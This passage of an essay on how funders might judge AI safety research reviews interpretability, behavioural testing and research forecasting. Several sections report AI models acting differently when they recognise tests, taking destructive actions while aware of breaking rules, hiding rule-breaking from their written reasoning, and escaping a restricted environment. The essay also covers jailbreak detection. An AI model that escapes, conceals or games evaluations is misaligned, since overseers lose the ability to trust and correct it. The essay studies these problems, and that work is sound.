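Richard Ngo mostly avoided giving a theory of change, an account of how AI safety work would lead to a safer world. When McLean asked how AI safety could help, Ngo talked about building good institutions that do good science. McLean then asked for a theory of change, and Ngo said, "I can make up answers to this, but I mostly try not to." He thought that understanding things helps in ways nobody can predict, and that the history of science is mostly one of failed plans and accidental discoveries. A handful of the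 other experts also thought that people in AI safety spend too much time on such theories.

### Interpretability after the interviews

The experts who liked interpretability had different hopes for it. Evan Hubinger thought it was the only way to completely rule out that a model was deceiving people. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, put it in the "big if true" category. Ajeya Cotra wanted more of the field's effort to go into behavioural tests. She thought they might provide up to 85 percent of what was needed, while interpretability could provide all of it only with breakthroughs that might not come in time.

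In 2024 many researchers put their hopes in sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to describe the activity inside an AI model as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Ideally, each item would match a concept people can understand, such as "the user is lying". The two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team at the time were to make sparse autoencoders work on larger models and to study the basic science of them. *EIS XIII* (2024) complained that Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders consisted of attractive demonstrations and did not yet show that the technique could compete with other ways of finding faults in a model.

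Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind then ran such a competition. They wanted to detect when a user asked a model for something harmful, including when the request came with a "jailbreak", text designed to trick the model into complying. They expected a detector built from a few understandable concepts to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would be less likely to have learned accidental features of the training examples.

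The result was the opposite. A linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, was nearly perfect, even on new kinds of jailbreak. A detector that used a single concept from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 concepts could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

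Smith and colleagues said this result alone would not have changed their plans, since other tasks might suit the technique better. But other groups were getting similar results. The one clear benefit in the DeepMind project was that sparse autoencoders had helped the team notice flaws in its data, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could do that too. The DeepMind team decided to put less work into the technique.

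By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed direction more broadly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team has given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now works on whatever safety problems suit its skills. Progress toward the original goal had been disappointing, and most existing techniques struggled with newer models' long chains of reasoning and complicated tasks. The team does not call that goal useless, and says it can't rule out that more time and investment would make it work. Nanda put it more bluntly in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, saying "This idea that we could fully understand the model hasn't really panned out." He saw no realistic way to get the robust guarantees some people want.

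But interpretability had also produced one of its most useful results in the same year. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell to zero. According to Google DeepMind, this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to recognising a test. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

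That figure is inexact because subtracting the pattern only partly stopped the model from recognising tests, and such changes can have side effects that look like bad behaviour. But the original zero was plainly misleading, and it took people who study the insides of models to correct it. They didn't need a deep understanding of the model. The best pattern came from comparing its activity on just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

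So the six experts who picked interpretability were partly right. If the funder had backed a team in 2023 because the team hoped to decode a network completely, she would probably have been disappointed by 2025, unless it was willing to switch to simpler methods. Warren Weaver and CIFAR were similarly right about a field and wrong about some of the methods.

### Interpretability in 2026

Anthropic has since made interpretability a regular part of its safety assessments. In June 2026, it reported that a model called Mythos 5 sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's researchers concluded from the model's internal activity that it was aware of breaking the rules as it did so.

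They had seen something similar in an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes how early versions escaped from a restricted environment and then posted about it on public websites. Interpretability tools detected internal features related to concealment and strategic manipulation. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model, says that such features were often active when the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning didn't show it. Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before its staff could use the model for autonomous tasks. Interpretability researchers were among those involved.

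These results also count against the most pessimistic forecasts. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argued that using interpretability to check models for deception was out of reach. Researchers can now find some signs of concealment that don't show in a model's words. They still can't prove that a model is concealing nothing, which is what Hubinger hoped for and is much harder.

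People who know the field well still draw opposite conclusions about interpretability. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called working out what models are thinking "a task of overriding importance". In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, someone who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of important safety problems said that its disappointing results were "entirely foreseeable". Many people say that in hindsight, but this person had at least left a record. Still, leaving a topic off a list isn't an estimate of how likely it is to fail, and the results have not been all bad.

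Another commenter, Richard (apparently Richard Ngo), thought DeepMind's new approach would make important discoveries less likely. He said it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will change the world, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have done so for their theories, especially before they had thought of them. Someone replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. A third commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven the AI research that created the danger.

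Ngo's argument is a serious objection to the history-book test, since it implies that people can't imagine the most important chapters. But Newton and Darwin are extreme successes, and nobody has counted the equally curious people whose work led nowhere. The argument may persuade the funder to back some curious scientists, but it doesn't help her choose among them.

### Behavioural tests in company decisions and law

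Companies have used behavioural tests more directly when deciding what to release. Many have adopted frontier safety policies, which *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes as conditional red lines. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must strengthen its security or other safeguards. Painter works at METR, which designs such tests.

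The clearest case is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first released in April 2026 only to a limited group of people who defend computer systems and to companies that maintain critical software. According to *Overview*, from the same set of summaries as *Section 4a*, the release was limited because of the model's skill at hacking. The model passed every task in Cybench, a standard test of that skill. Anthropic hoped to offer models of this level to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

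Tests also influence more routine decisions. Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to invent a new one. It released the model with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. METR's own tests of whether the model could speed up AI research agreed with Anthropic's findings. For another model, Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) relies partly on a comparison with a model already on general release. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new alignment problems.

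Governments have made some testing compulsory. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk. But in September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required safety tests and a way to shut models down. The state later passed a milder transparency law.

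The four experts who picked behavioural evaluations therefore have the best record so far, if a pick counts as good when people use the research to make decisions. Some of this testing would have happened without the AI safety community, because companies test their products and governments worry about hacking and weapons. Jamie Bernardi, one of the interviewees, thought the community's contribution was tests for AI systems seizing power. He said safety standards would not have included these tests without the community's stories about such takeovers.

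But a test result only reduces risk if somebody acts on it, and the commitments to act have weakened. *Have we already lost?* (2026), by someone who helped propose the original policies, says the first idea was for companies to stop developing a model if tests showed it was dangerous. Most later policies were less strict, many did not mention withdrawing a model, and Anthropic has loosened its own. The researchers who built the tests could hardly have prevented this, and the value of their work depended on other people's later decisions.

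It also depended on interpretability. The tests of Sonnet 4.5 had stopped working, and looking inside the model partly repaired them. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. Using it, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was in a test in 16 to 26 percent of benchmark transcripts, compared with less than 1 percent of real conversations. The funder has been asking which of her two projects a historian would mention. A historian of 2025 might cover both in a single paragraph because each made the other more useful, and she will miss that if she scores them separately.

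### Regulation and culture

The experts' other answers are harder to judge. Seven credited regulation in their imagined success. The EU's AI law gives that answer some support, but American policy moved the other way in January 2025, when the new administration repealed the previous president's order on AI. Three experts wanted to slow AI down, but it has sped up.

A safety mindset among AI developers is even harder to measure. *Have we already lost?* notes that most safety teams at AI companies and government safety institutes still existed in 2026, and that many had grown. But a company can employ a large safety team and ignore it. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an alignment researcher's summary of his intuitions, says that more capable models have also been better aligned by several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. It also says that society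 as a whole is unprepared. The experts could have been right about what would help and wrong about whether anyone would do it, and a few more years of news won't be enough to judge the two separately.

### Why attention is not importance

Checking which research agendas have grown seems like an objective way to score the picks. A dataset compiled in 2026 lists 323 events in the history of AI safety since 2005 and gives yearly counts of preprints that match search terms for each agenda.

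| Year | RLHF | Mechanistic interpretability | AI safety overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 69 | 351 |
| 2022 | 43 | 81 | 427 |
| 2023 | 275 | 125 | 890 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 257 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 657 | 3,813 |

RLHF has clearly fared best by paper count, with 71 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2021. It grew because companies adopted it and related techniques as a standard way to turn a language model into a product. Most people writing those papers probably don't think of themselves as working on safety. The growth is therefore strong evidence that RLHF is useful to companies, but it doesn't resolve the dispute over whether RLHF made the world safer.

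Interpretability has also grown, but roughly in line with AI safety as a whole. Its papers multiplied by 9.5 between 2021 and 2025, while AI safety papers overall multiplied by 10.9, though interpretability grew somewhat faster than the field after 2023, when the interviews began. This growth doesn't necessarily mean the research succeeded, because the count includes papers that find a technique doesn't work. The number of interpretability papers more than doubled in 2025, the year DeepMind's team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders and gave up on full reverse-engineering.

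The counts also depend on the search terms. When the compiler stopped searching for "interpretability" by itself, which appears throughout machine learning, the count for that agenda fell severalfold. The search terms for "agent foundations", the mathematical study of idealised reasoners that MIRI began in earnest around 2013, match almost nothing from before 2024, because the name became common long after the work began.

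Ranking research areas by grant money gives a different order. The dataset includes only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, against roughly $97 million for evaluations, nearly all of it from 2024 and 2025. If papers and grants both measured importance, they should agree more closely. The grant figures leave out what companies spend on their own researchers, and Anthropic and DeepMind have paid for a great deal of interpretability research. The figures also count some government budgets in full, including any money not yet spent.

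Agendas also disappear for different reasons. Reward modelling (training a model to predict people's judgments) has no separate entry in the dataset after 2017 because it became part of RLHF. Agent foundations faded, and MIRI turned from technical research to communication and policy in 2024 without having solved the problems it set out to solve.

Someone who used the history-book test in 2013 would very likely have given the longest chapters to MIRI's mathematics and the philosophy of global risk. Work on foundations and strategy makes up 67 percent of the dataset's events up to 2013, but only 6 percent of those from 2024 onwards. The early figure is rough because it is based on nine events. Even so, the field changed almost completely in about a decade, and the funder is trying to predict further ahead than that.

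But an agenda can matter even if it later fades. Some people estimate that about half the thinking about alignment before 2018 took place around MIRI, through its workshops, teaching materials and papers. In 2019, Hubinger and several colleagues, some of them at MIRI, described how training might produce a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, which companies now test for. Hubinger told McLean that theory had been the best available work at the time, because there were no capable general-purpose models to run experiments on. By the time of the interview, he thought all the best work was experimental. A ranking of agendas can therefore be right when someone makes it and wrong four years later, and a historian who sees only the later period may undervalue the theory.

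### The plan of 2024

Reviews of past plans are more informative than counts of papers, because they compare what people intended with what happened. *Have we already lost?* tries to do this for the AI safety community as a whole. Its first part describes the plan as its author understood it in the middle of 2024:

1. Buy time, mainly by getting companies to promise that they would pause if tests showed serious danger.
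2. Build AI systems that are good enough to help with research, and find ways to keep them safe enough to use. These methods didn't have to work on much more powerful systems.
3. Use the AI systems' work to solve the remaining technical and political problems.

The third step got the least attention, and many people hoped to improvise it. To carry out the plan, people invested heavily in Anthropic, behavioural tests, and practical techniques for current models. They also explored approaches that weren't feasible yet, such as mechanistic interpretability, hoping AI systems could take over the work later.

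By April 2026 the results were mixed. The promises to pause had weakened, AI was advancing quickly, and the US government was hostile to AI safety. None of the most ambitious technical agendas had produced major results. But practical alignment techniques had kept working on more capable models than some people had expected. Models were still bad at acting covertly, their written reasoning was still fairly honest, and nobody had seen one deliberately sabotage the company developing it. Anthropic had also caught up with its competitors, which many had doubted it could do.

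On this account, the modest techniques did better than expected and the grand ones did worse, which fits what happened to interpretability. People who imagine a history book would probably have predicted the opposite, since grand ideas make better chapters. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because according to the review, the plan was to prepare interpretability for AI systems to work on later, so nobody should have expected it to yield benefits by 2026.

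The review has other weaknesses. Its author wrote it very quickly and described the 2024 plan two years afterwards. People tend to misremember what they used to expect, so a document from 2024 that gave probabilities would be better evidence. A commenter also objected that the plan belonged to people around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, rather than to the whole field, and that other groups had worked to keep different plans possible.

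The success of one part of a plan also depends on the others. Researchers produced the tests for dangerous abilities that the plan required, but the tests mostly didn't trigger the pauses that were supposed to buy time, because the promises to pause were too weak. The tests would therefore count as a success if graded alone, even though the first step of the plan would count as a failure.

### Judging old bets

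One of the largest early grants in the dataset is also one of the hardest to judge, even though grants should be easier to judge than plans because funders know what they paid for. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, about 70 percent of Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety that year. A grantmaker using the history-book test would have scored a remarkable success, because histories of AI will include OpenAI.

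People still disagree about whether OpenAI has made the world safer. Five of McLean's interviewees thought it was probably bad that people worried about AI safety had helped to create OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, since the three companies now compete to build more powerful systems. Filan compared this to people very concerned about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT got politicians interested in AI. The grant's effect is also uncertain, because OpenAI already had very rich backers and might have developed in much the same way without the $30 million.

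One alignment researcher, when asked which safety research had already reduced the risk, suggested an easier question. If AI became dangerous today because the leading companies were suddenly given far more computing power, which techniques would they use? He expected them to use RLHF with the best evaluations available, and to train on examples designed to make the model fail. He also thought that years of argument about deceptive AI would make people more likely to notice the warning signs, and that there was a modest chance interpretability would find a serious problem in time.

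This thought experiment still involves imagining a future, but one that begins today, with existing techniques and companies. People can check parts of the answer by asking the companies what they would do. It undervalues research that will need another ten years and work whose main use is to help other researchers. The same researcher thought that most safety research has its effect in that indirect way. He also expected the staffing of the companies' alignment teams and the companies' governance to be quite important, though harder to trace back to any research.

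## Do scored forecasts of research predict better?

Alignment researchers' old picks are hard to grade because almost nobody attached a date or a probability to them. In scored forecasting, the main alternative to imagined hindsight, a forecaster says what will happen, by when, and how likely it is, and somebody checks later. People have done this for hundreds of predictions about grants and for the results of dozens of studies. On average, their forecasts are informative but too optimistic, and the scores let people correct some of the errors. Nobody appears to have compared scored forecasts with imagined hindsight on the same projects, so the evidence shows only how well scored forecasts do by themselves.

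### A worked example

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and result. Say the funder made four forecasts about the interpretability project:

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team releases a working tool within a year | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Another group reproduces the main result within two years | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
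| An AI company uses the tool within two years | 30% | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| The funder wants to renew the grant | 70% | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |

The errors add up to 0.58, so her score is 0.58 / 4, or 0.145. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who said 50 percent every time would score 0.25.

A forecaster can get a low score without skill. If 5 percent of projects matter, a forecaster who says "5 percent" about all of them scores only 0.0475. The funder therefore has to compare a forecaster's score with the one she would have got by quoting the base rate.

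### Open Philanthropy's grant predictions

Open Philanthropy encourages its staff to make predictions when they recommend a grant. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports the results. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 as true or false. In a typical prediction, a staff member gave a 70 percent chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date.

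The average Brier score was 0.217. About half of the predictions came true, so saying 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. The gap between the two numbers has two parts:

0.217 ≈ 0.25 + 0.004 − 0.037

The 0.037 is what Prieto calls resolution, which is close to discrimination. With a base rate of 50 percent, it could be as high as 0.25. The remaining 0.004 is roughly the penalty for poor calibration. The staff's probabilities closely matched how often things happened, but the staff were not very good at telling which things would happen. A funder choosing between two projects needs discrimination more than calibration.

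Prieto relays a colleague's plausible explanation that people can become well calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but have to gather information about the case to improve their resolution. Most of these forecasts took seconds or minutes, and Prieto isn't sure that spending longer would be worth the effort.

The staff were overconfident when nearly certain. Events they gave more than a 90 percent chance happened only slightly more than half the time. But only eight scored predictions were that confident, so this could be partly bad luck. Someone recommending a grant also has a reason to sound sure of it.

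The scores also call for care because the person who made a prediction usually decided whether it had come true, and many overdue predictions had no score yet. Forecasts about the more distant future were no less accurate than the others. This offers limited reassurance to someone thinking about 2040, because only 13 percent of the predictions looked four or more years ahead, and Prieto suspects that staff avoided the long-range questions that seemed hardest.

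Many of the predictions were also about milestones, such as hiring people or finishing a report. The interpretability team could meet every milestone and still make no difference to how AI turns out.

### Forecasting what studies will find

Predictions about research results come closer to the funder's problem. The Social Science Prediction Platform is a website where researchers describe a study and ask other people to predict its results. More than 4,700 people made forecasts about its first 100 projects. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 53,298 forecasts and, for the 66 projects that had results, compared the forecasts with those results.

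The forecasters overestimated how much difference the treatments in these studies would make, but the average forecast for a treatment was still a good guide to its actual effect. A funder who overestimates every project can still rank them correctly. For example, she might expect three projects to produce gains of 10, 6 and 4 when they actually produce 5, 3 and 2. But her ranking can be wrong if she is more optimistic about some projects than others, as she may be about the research she has read most about.

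Academics were only slightly more accurate than other people, and familiarity with a study's field didn't help. In an earlier study by DellaVigna and Pope, which is even more relevant to the funder, experts as a group beat non-experts on most measures of accuracy, but not at ranking treatments by how well they worked.

On the platform, more confident forecasters were less accurate. The NeurIPS reviewers showed the opposite pattern, but they were judging finished papers. The funder has only proposals, so she should probably not treat her confidence about one as a sign that she is right.

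Some forecasters were consistently better than others, so DellaVigna and Vivalt give more weight to people with good records. They also shrink the forecasts to allow for the usual optimism. If past forecasts had averaged twice the real effects, for instance, a simple correction would be to halve the next one. The main advantage of keeping score is that it makes these corrections possible. The funder can't correct an imagined historian in the same way, because she has no record of how wrong that historian has been.

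### A trial that experts forecast badly

An average over many projects can hide large errors on individual ones. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues (2023) asked 280 academics, students and policy researchers to predict the results of one experiment in Pakistan. Politicians in a provincial assembly recorded phone messages for their constituents, some of which included a question that people could answer by pressing a key. The researchers tested whether the calls changed what people thought of their politician and government, and found that they did not.

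The forecasters expected small improvements of 0.05 to 0.10 standard deviations, but the actual changes ranged from −0.02 to 0.02. The average forecasts were often more than five times the real effects, though this ratio exaggerates the error because the real effects were close to zero. The forecasters' guesses about how people would respond were further off. They expected 49 percent to answer the phone and 51 percent of those people to answer the question, but the real figures were 73 and 24 percent.

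More worryingly, forecasters who said they knew this area of research hardly changed their estimates in response to new evidence. Before asking how many people would respond, the researchers told some forecasters that a pilot of the experiment had found nothing. Among forecasters who said they didn't know the area, this lowered the expected share of people answering the question by 16 percentage points.

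This finding comes from one trial and applies to only one of two response rates, and the people who saw the pilot results had also answered other questions first. Experts can also change their minds, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did when sparse autoencoders worked less well than it had hoped. Still, the finding is a reason to be careful when asking supporters of an agenda how much a bad early result should count against it.

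### Forecasting AI

A judgment about which alignment research will matter depends partly on how fast AI will improve. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts about many subjects, including AI. Some were experts in those subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Four were about tests of AI ability, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

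| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But the four questions are not independent, because language models improved faster than most people expected and that one surprise affected all four. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

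An error like this could easily change a ranking of research. Someone who thought in 2022 that such systems were decades away would have had good reason to prefer slow theoretical work to tests that companies could use within three years.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly or rarely happen. The funder can't predict from a trend whether a new line of research will work, so she can't replace her judgment with a rule like this.

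So far, the tournament gives her little reason to seek out the people with the best short-term records and ask them about 2040. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how large they thought the long-term risks were, so the accurate forecasters didn't share a view that she could adopt.

### AI models as judges of experiments

AI models can also make thousands of research forecasts for little money. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), AI models proposed 288 changes to small machine-learning programs, half meant to improve the program and half to make it worse. Five models then predicted how each change would affect the program's score.

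The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right about the direction 82 percent of the time. Its R², the share of the variation in the results that its forecasts accounted for, was 0.49. The weakest model, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13. These results were easier to forecast than the value of an alignment project, since each run took at most 15 minutes and ended in a single number.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimated large changes. That is true of changes that someone picks out afterwards because they were large, but a person using a forecast starts from the prediction. The paper's fitted line for Opus 5.5 has a slope of 0.61, and dividing 0.49 by 0.61 gives about 0.80. So when the model predicted a change of a certain size, the real change averaged about four fifths of that. For someone using them to choose, the forecasts were slightly too extreme, and shrinking them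 would help.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used much larger experiments, most of them on how to train language models. Claude Opus 5 ranked experiments by their predicted results. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the real ones when it had only a description of the setting and the proposed change, and 0.77 when it could also read the records of earlier experiments in the same setting.

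In one setting, making the model reason for longer raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records raised it to 0.89 without any extra reasoning. If the same is true of people, the funder would learn more from records of how past alignment projects turned out than from imagining 2040 in greater detail.

But alignment researchers don't have such a file, and nobody has records from the AI systems of 2040. A second test is a closer comparison, because the model had records only from other settings. Those records raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73, so experience does carry over, but less well. Experience from other settings can also mislead. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of a training technique called Muon would help one system, because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. But that system was already using Muon, and the variant made it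 worse.

Better forecasts have so far led to modest gains in practice. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used a language model to choose which experiments an AI research agent should run, which raised the agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711. Letting the model run small pilot experiments first raised the score to 0.729, so the pilot results added to what the model could tell from reading.

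### Ranking ideas before anyone tries them

The funder is comparing proposals, and Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) studied a similar task in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training, and tested whether a language model could pick the one that had done better in experiments. After they trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it look up earlier papers, it chose correctly in 77 percent of 1,585 new pairs.

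Without the special training, leading models scored around 50 percent, which may reflect some skill, though Wen and colleagues treat it as guessing. They showed each pair twice, in both orders, and counted a model as wrong if it changed its answer, so random guessing would have scored only 25 percent. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan have since trained much smaller models for the same kind of task (*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, 2026).

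Wen and colleagues also had 25 experts judge 45 of the pairs, with five people voting on each. The majority was right on 22 pairs, about the same as chance, and the trained system was right on 29. "Alignment" was one of the five topics, but it supplied at most 12 pairs. The task was also always to predict which method scored higher on existing tests, and an alignment method can do that but still fail on a more capable system.

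The experts' votes matched the majority 75 percent of the time, but each majority included the expert's own vote. Five people voting by coin flip would match their own majority 69 percent of the time.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, written by either a human expert or an AI model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work. Reviewers had scored the ideas from 1 to 10 beforehand, and reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored the finished projects.

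| | Expected effectiveness | Effectiveness once carried out | Overall score before | Overall score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before anyone carried out the projects, the AI ideas looked clearly better than the human ones. Afterwards they scored lower, but 43 projects are too few to show that they were worse. It is well established, though, that scores fell much more for the AI ideas than for the human ones.

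Most scores given before the work was done correlated only weakly with the scores given after it. The AI ideas that had seemed more exciting tended to be less exciting once somebody had tried them. Some of this is noise, because reviewers disagree even about finished papers. But a funder who imagines a chapter about a project is, like the first set of reviewers, reacting to an idea nobody has tried yet. Six of the 43 projects were about safety, too few to analyse separately.

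### Have the models already read the answers?

A model can seem to predict a result that was in its training data. This leakage is the main problem with testing AI judges on old research. Bansal and colleagues used public competitions from past years and report no check on whether the models had been trained on solutions to them. The changes to the programs were new, but a model trained on text about the winning entries would still have had an advantage.

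Wen and colleagues took more care to prevent leakage. At least one idea in every test pair came out after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the system could look up only papers from before that date. They also tested the system on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, and it got 21 (64 percent) right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time. The drop from 77 percent in the main test could be due to leakage in that test, harder pairs in the second test, or chance.

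The evidence from social science is stronger. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments with 469 effects. Its predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and they stayed accurate for studies that were not yet public when its training data ended. Like the human forecasters on the prediction platform, it overestimated effect sizes. A model trained on a great deal of human writing may be especially good at predicting survey answers, and that skill may not carry over to predicting how a future AI system will behave.

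The surest protection is to ask about something that hasn't happened yet. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) did this with 30 technology projects still raising money on Kickstarter. AI models and people ranked the projects by how much they expected each to raise. The best model's ranking correlated at 0.74 with the final ranking, and several other models exceeded 0.60. The correlations for 346 managers and three trained investors ranged from 0.04 to 0.45.

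Leakage can't explain that result, but the task was very different from judging research. The winner was whichever project raised the most money from the public, which was known as soon as fundraising closed. A project can raise a lot of money for a product that never works. If the result bears on the history-book test at all, it suggests that models might be good at guessing which research people will find impressive, which is closer to credit than to counterfactual contribution.

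Leakage would be especially bad in a test on past alignment research. The training data of a 2026 model probably includes years of argument about RLHF. If someone gave the model proposals from 2017 and asked which would matter, its answers would draw on real hindsight. Telling it to ignore what happened might work no better than it did for Fischhoff's readers.

### Questions that never resolve

People could check nearly all of these forecasts within minutes, months or a few years. Longer-range forecasts are harder to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at old forecasts of ten years or more and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because they were often too vague to judge. For existential risk, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, add that feedback on accuracy is slow and that good stand-ins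 for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

Forecasters sometimes get around this by naming a judge. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Someone at Open Philanthropy estimated a 75 percent chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. These questions are small versions of the history-book test, except that a real person eventually gives the verdict.

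Whether a piece of research mattered is still a matter of opinion, and well-informed people disagree about RLHF years after it became standard. A forecaster who predicted in 2017 that most leading chatbots would use RLHF by 2023 would have earned an excellent Brier score. A forecast that RLHF would make the world safer could not have been scored the same way, because no resolution date would have settled the question.

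## How should imagined hindsight be used when ranking research?

Imagined hindsight is safest when the funder uses it to find facts and arguments she has overlooked, and then checks them. The imagined story itself shouldn't change her ranking. The procedure below is meant to separate those facts and arguments from the story. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and some steps have better support than others. In the table, direct evidence comes from people judging research proposals or grants, and indirect evidence comes from other tasks.

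| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Rank the projects without the exercise | Indirect |
| 2. Have people write separately before they talk | Direct, but about agreement, not accuracy |
| 3. Explain success, failure and no effect for every project | Indirect for success and failure, only an argument for no effect |
| 4. Ask whether someone else would have done the work anyway | Only an argument |
| 5. Turn each story into dated predictions | Direct evidence that funders can do it, none that they then choose better |
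| 6. Revise the ranking and record why | Only an argument |
| 7. Score the predictions later | Indirect |

### The first ranking

Suppose in January 2027 the funder can afford only one of two one-year grants. One would pay for the interpretability team to build a detector that spots deception from a model's internal activity. The other would pay for the testing team to write 150 workplace tasks that tempt an AI agent to hide a mistake.

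She first decides to estimate the chance that, by the end of 2029, a leading AI company changes how it tests or releases a model because of the project, and wouldn't have done so without her grant. She and two colleagues each write down their estimates without seeing each other's. They give the interpretability project 35, 25 and 15 percent, an average of 25, and the testing project 10, 20 and 30 percent, an average of 20. So the interpretability project ranks first, although one of the three gives the testing project the higher chance.

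Without these numbers, she couldn't tell later what the exercise had changed. Fischhoff's study of Nixon's trips showed that people remember their old estimates badly.

The case for writing separately comes from grant panels. Wang describes a study in which two panels scored the same 65 proposals. After discussion, the panels' scores agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores had. In another study, discussion moved about one application in ten across a likely funding line, more often down than up. Adding reviewers helps more than discussion does. In a trial described in the UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)*, the consistency of reviewers' scores rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the funder's three-person average is still quite noisy. Her colleagues should still meet, because one may know something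 the others don't, but only after sending her their scores and reasons.

### Three stories for each project

Each person then writes three short histories of each project, set at the end of 2029. In one the project succeeded, in one it failed, and in one it went as planned but changed nothing. They all do this for both projects, so that the explanation effect doesn't favour one of them. They also start with different projects, in case the first or last story has more influence. These are some of the reasons they come up with:

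| | Interpretability project | Testing project |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Companies already record internal activity, so engineers could add the detector in a week | Companies had no tasks like these and started using them within a month |
| Failure | The detector learned the quirks of staged lies and missed real ones | Models recognised the tasks as tests and behaved well |
| No effect | Other groups built equally good detectors in the same year | A company saw bad results and released its model anyway |

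The story of no effect is the least familiar of the three, though many competent projects probably end that way.

The funder picks out the reasons she can check before she has to decide, rather than counting them all. She writes to researchers at two AI companies and learns that two other groups already have early versions of such a detector. She also asks the testing team what it will do if models recognise the tasks. The team hadn't planned for this, and agrees to measure how often it happens and replace the tasks that models recognise. The exercise has produced one new fact and one better proposal, and both would be useful even if every story turned out to be wrong.

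### Would someone else have done it?

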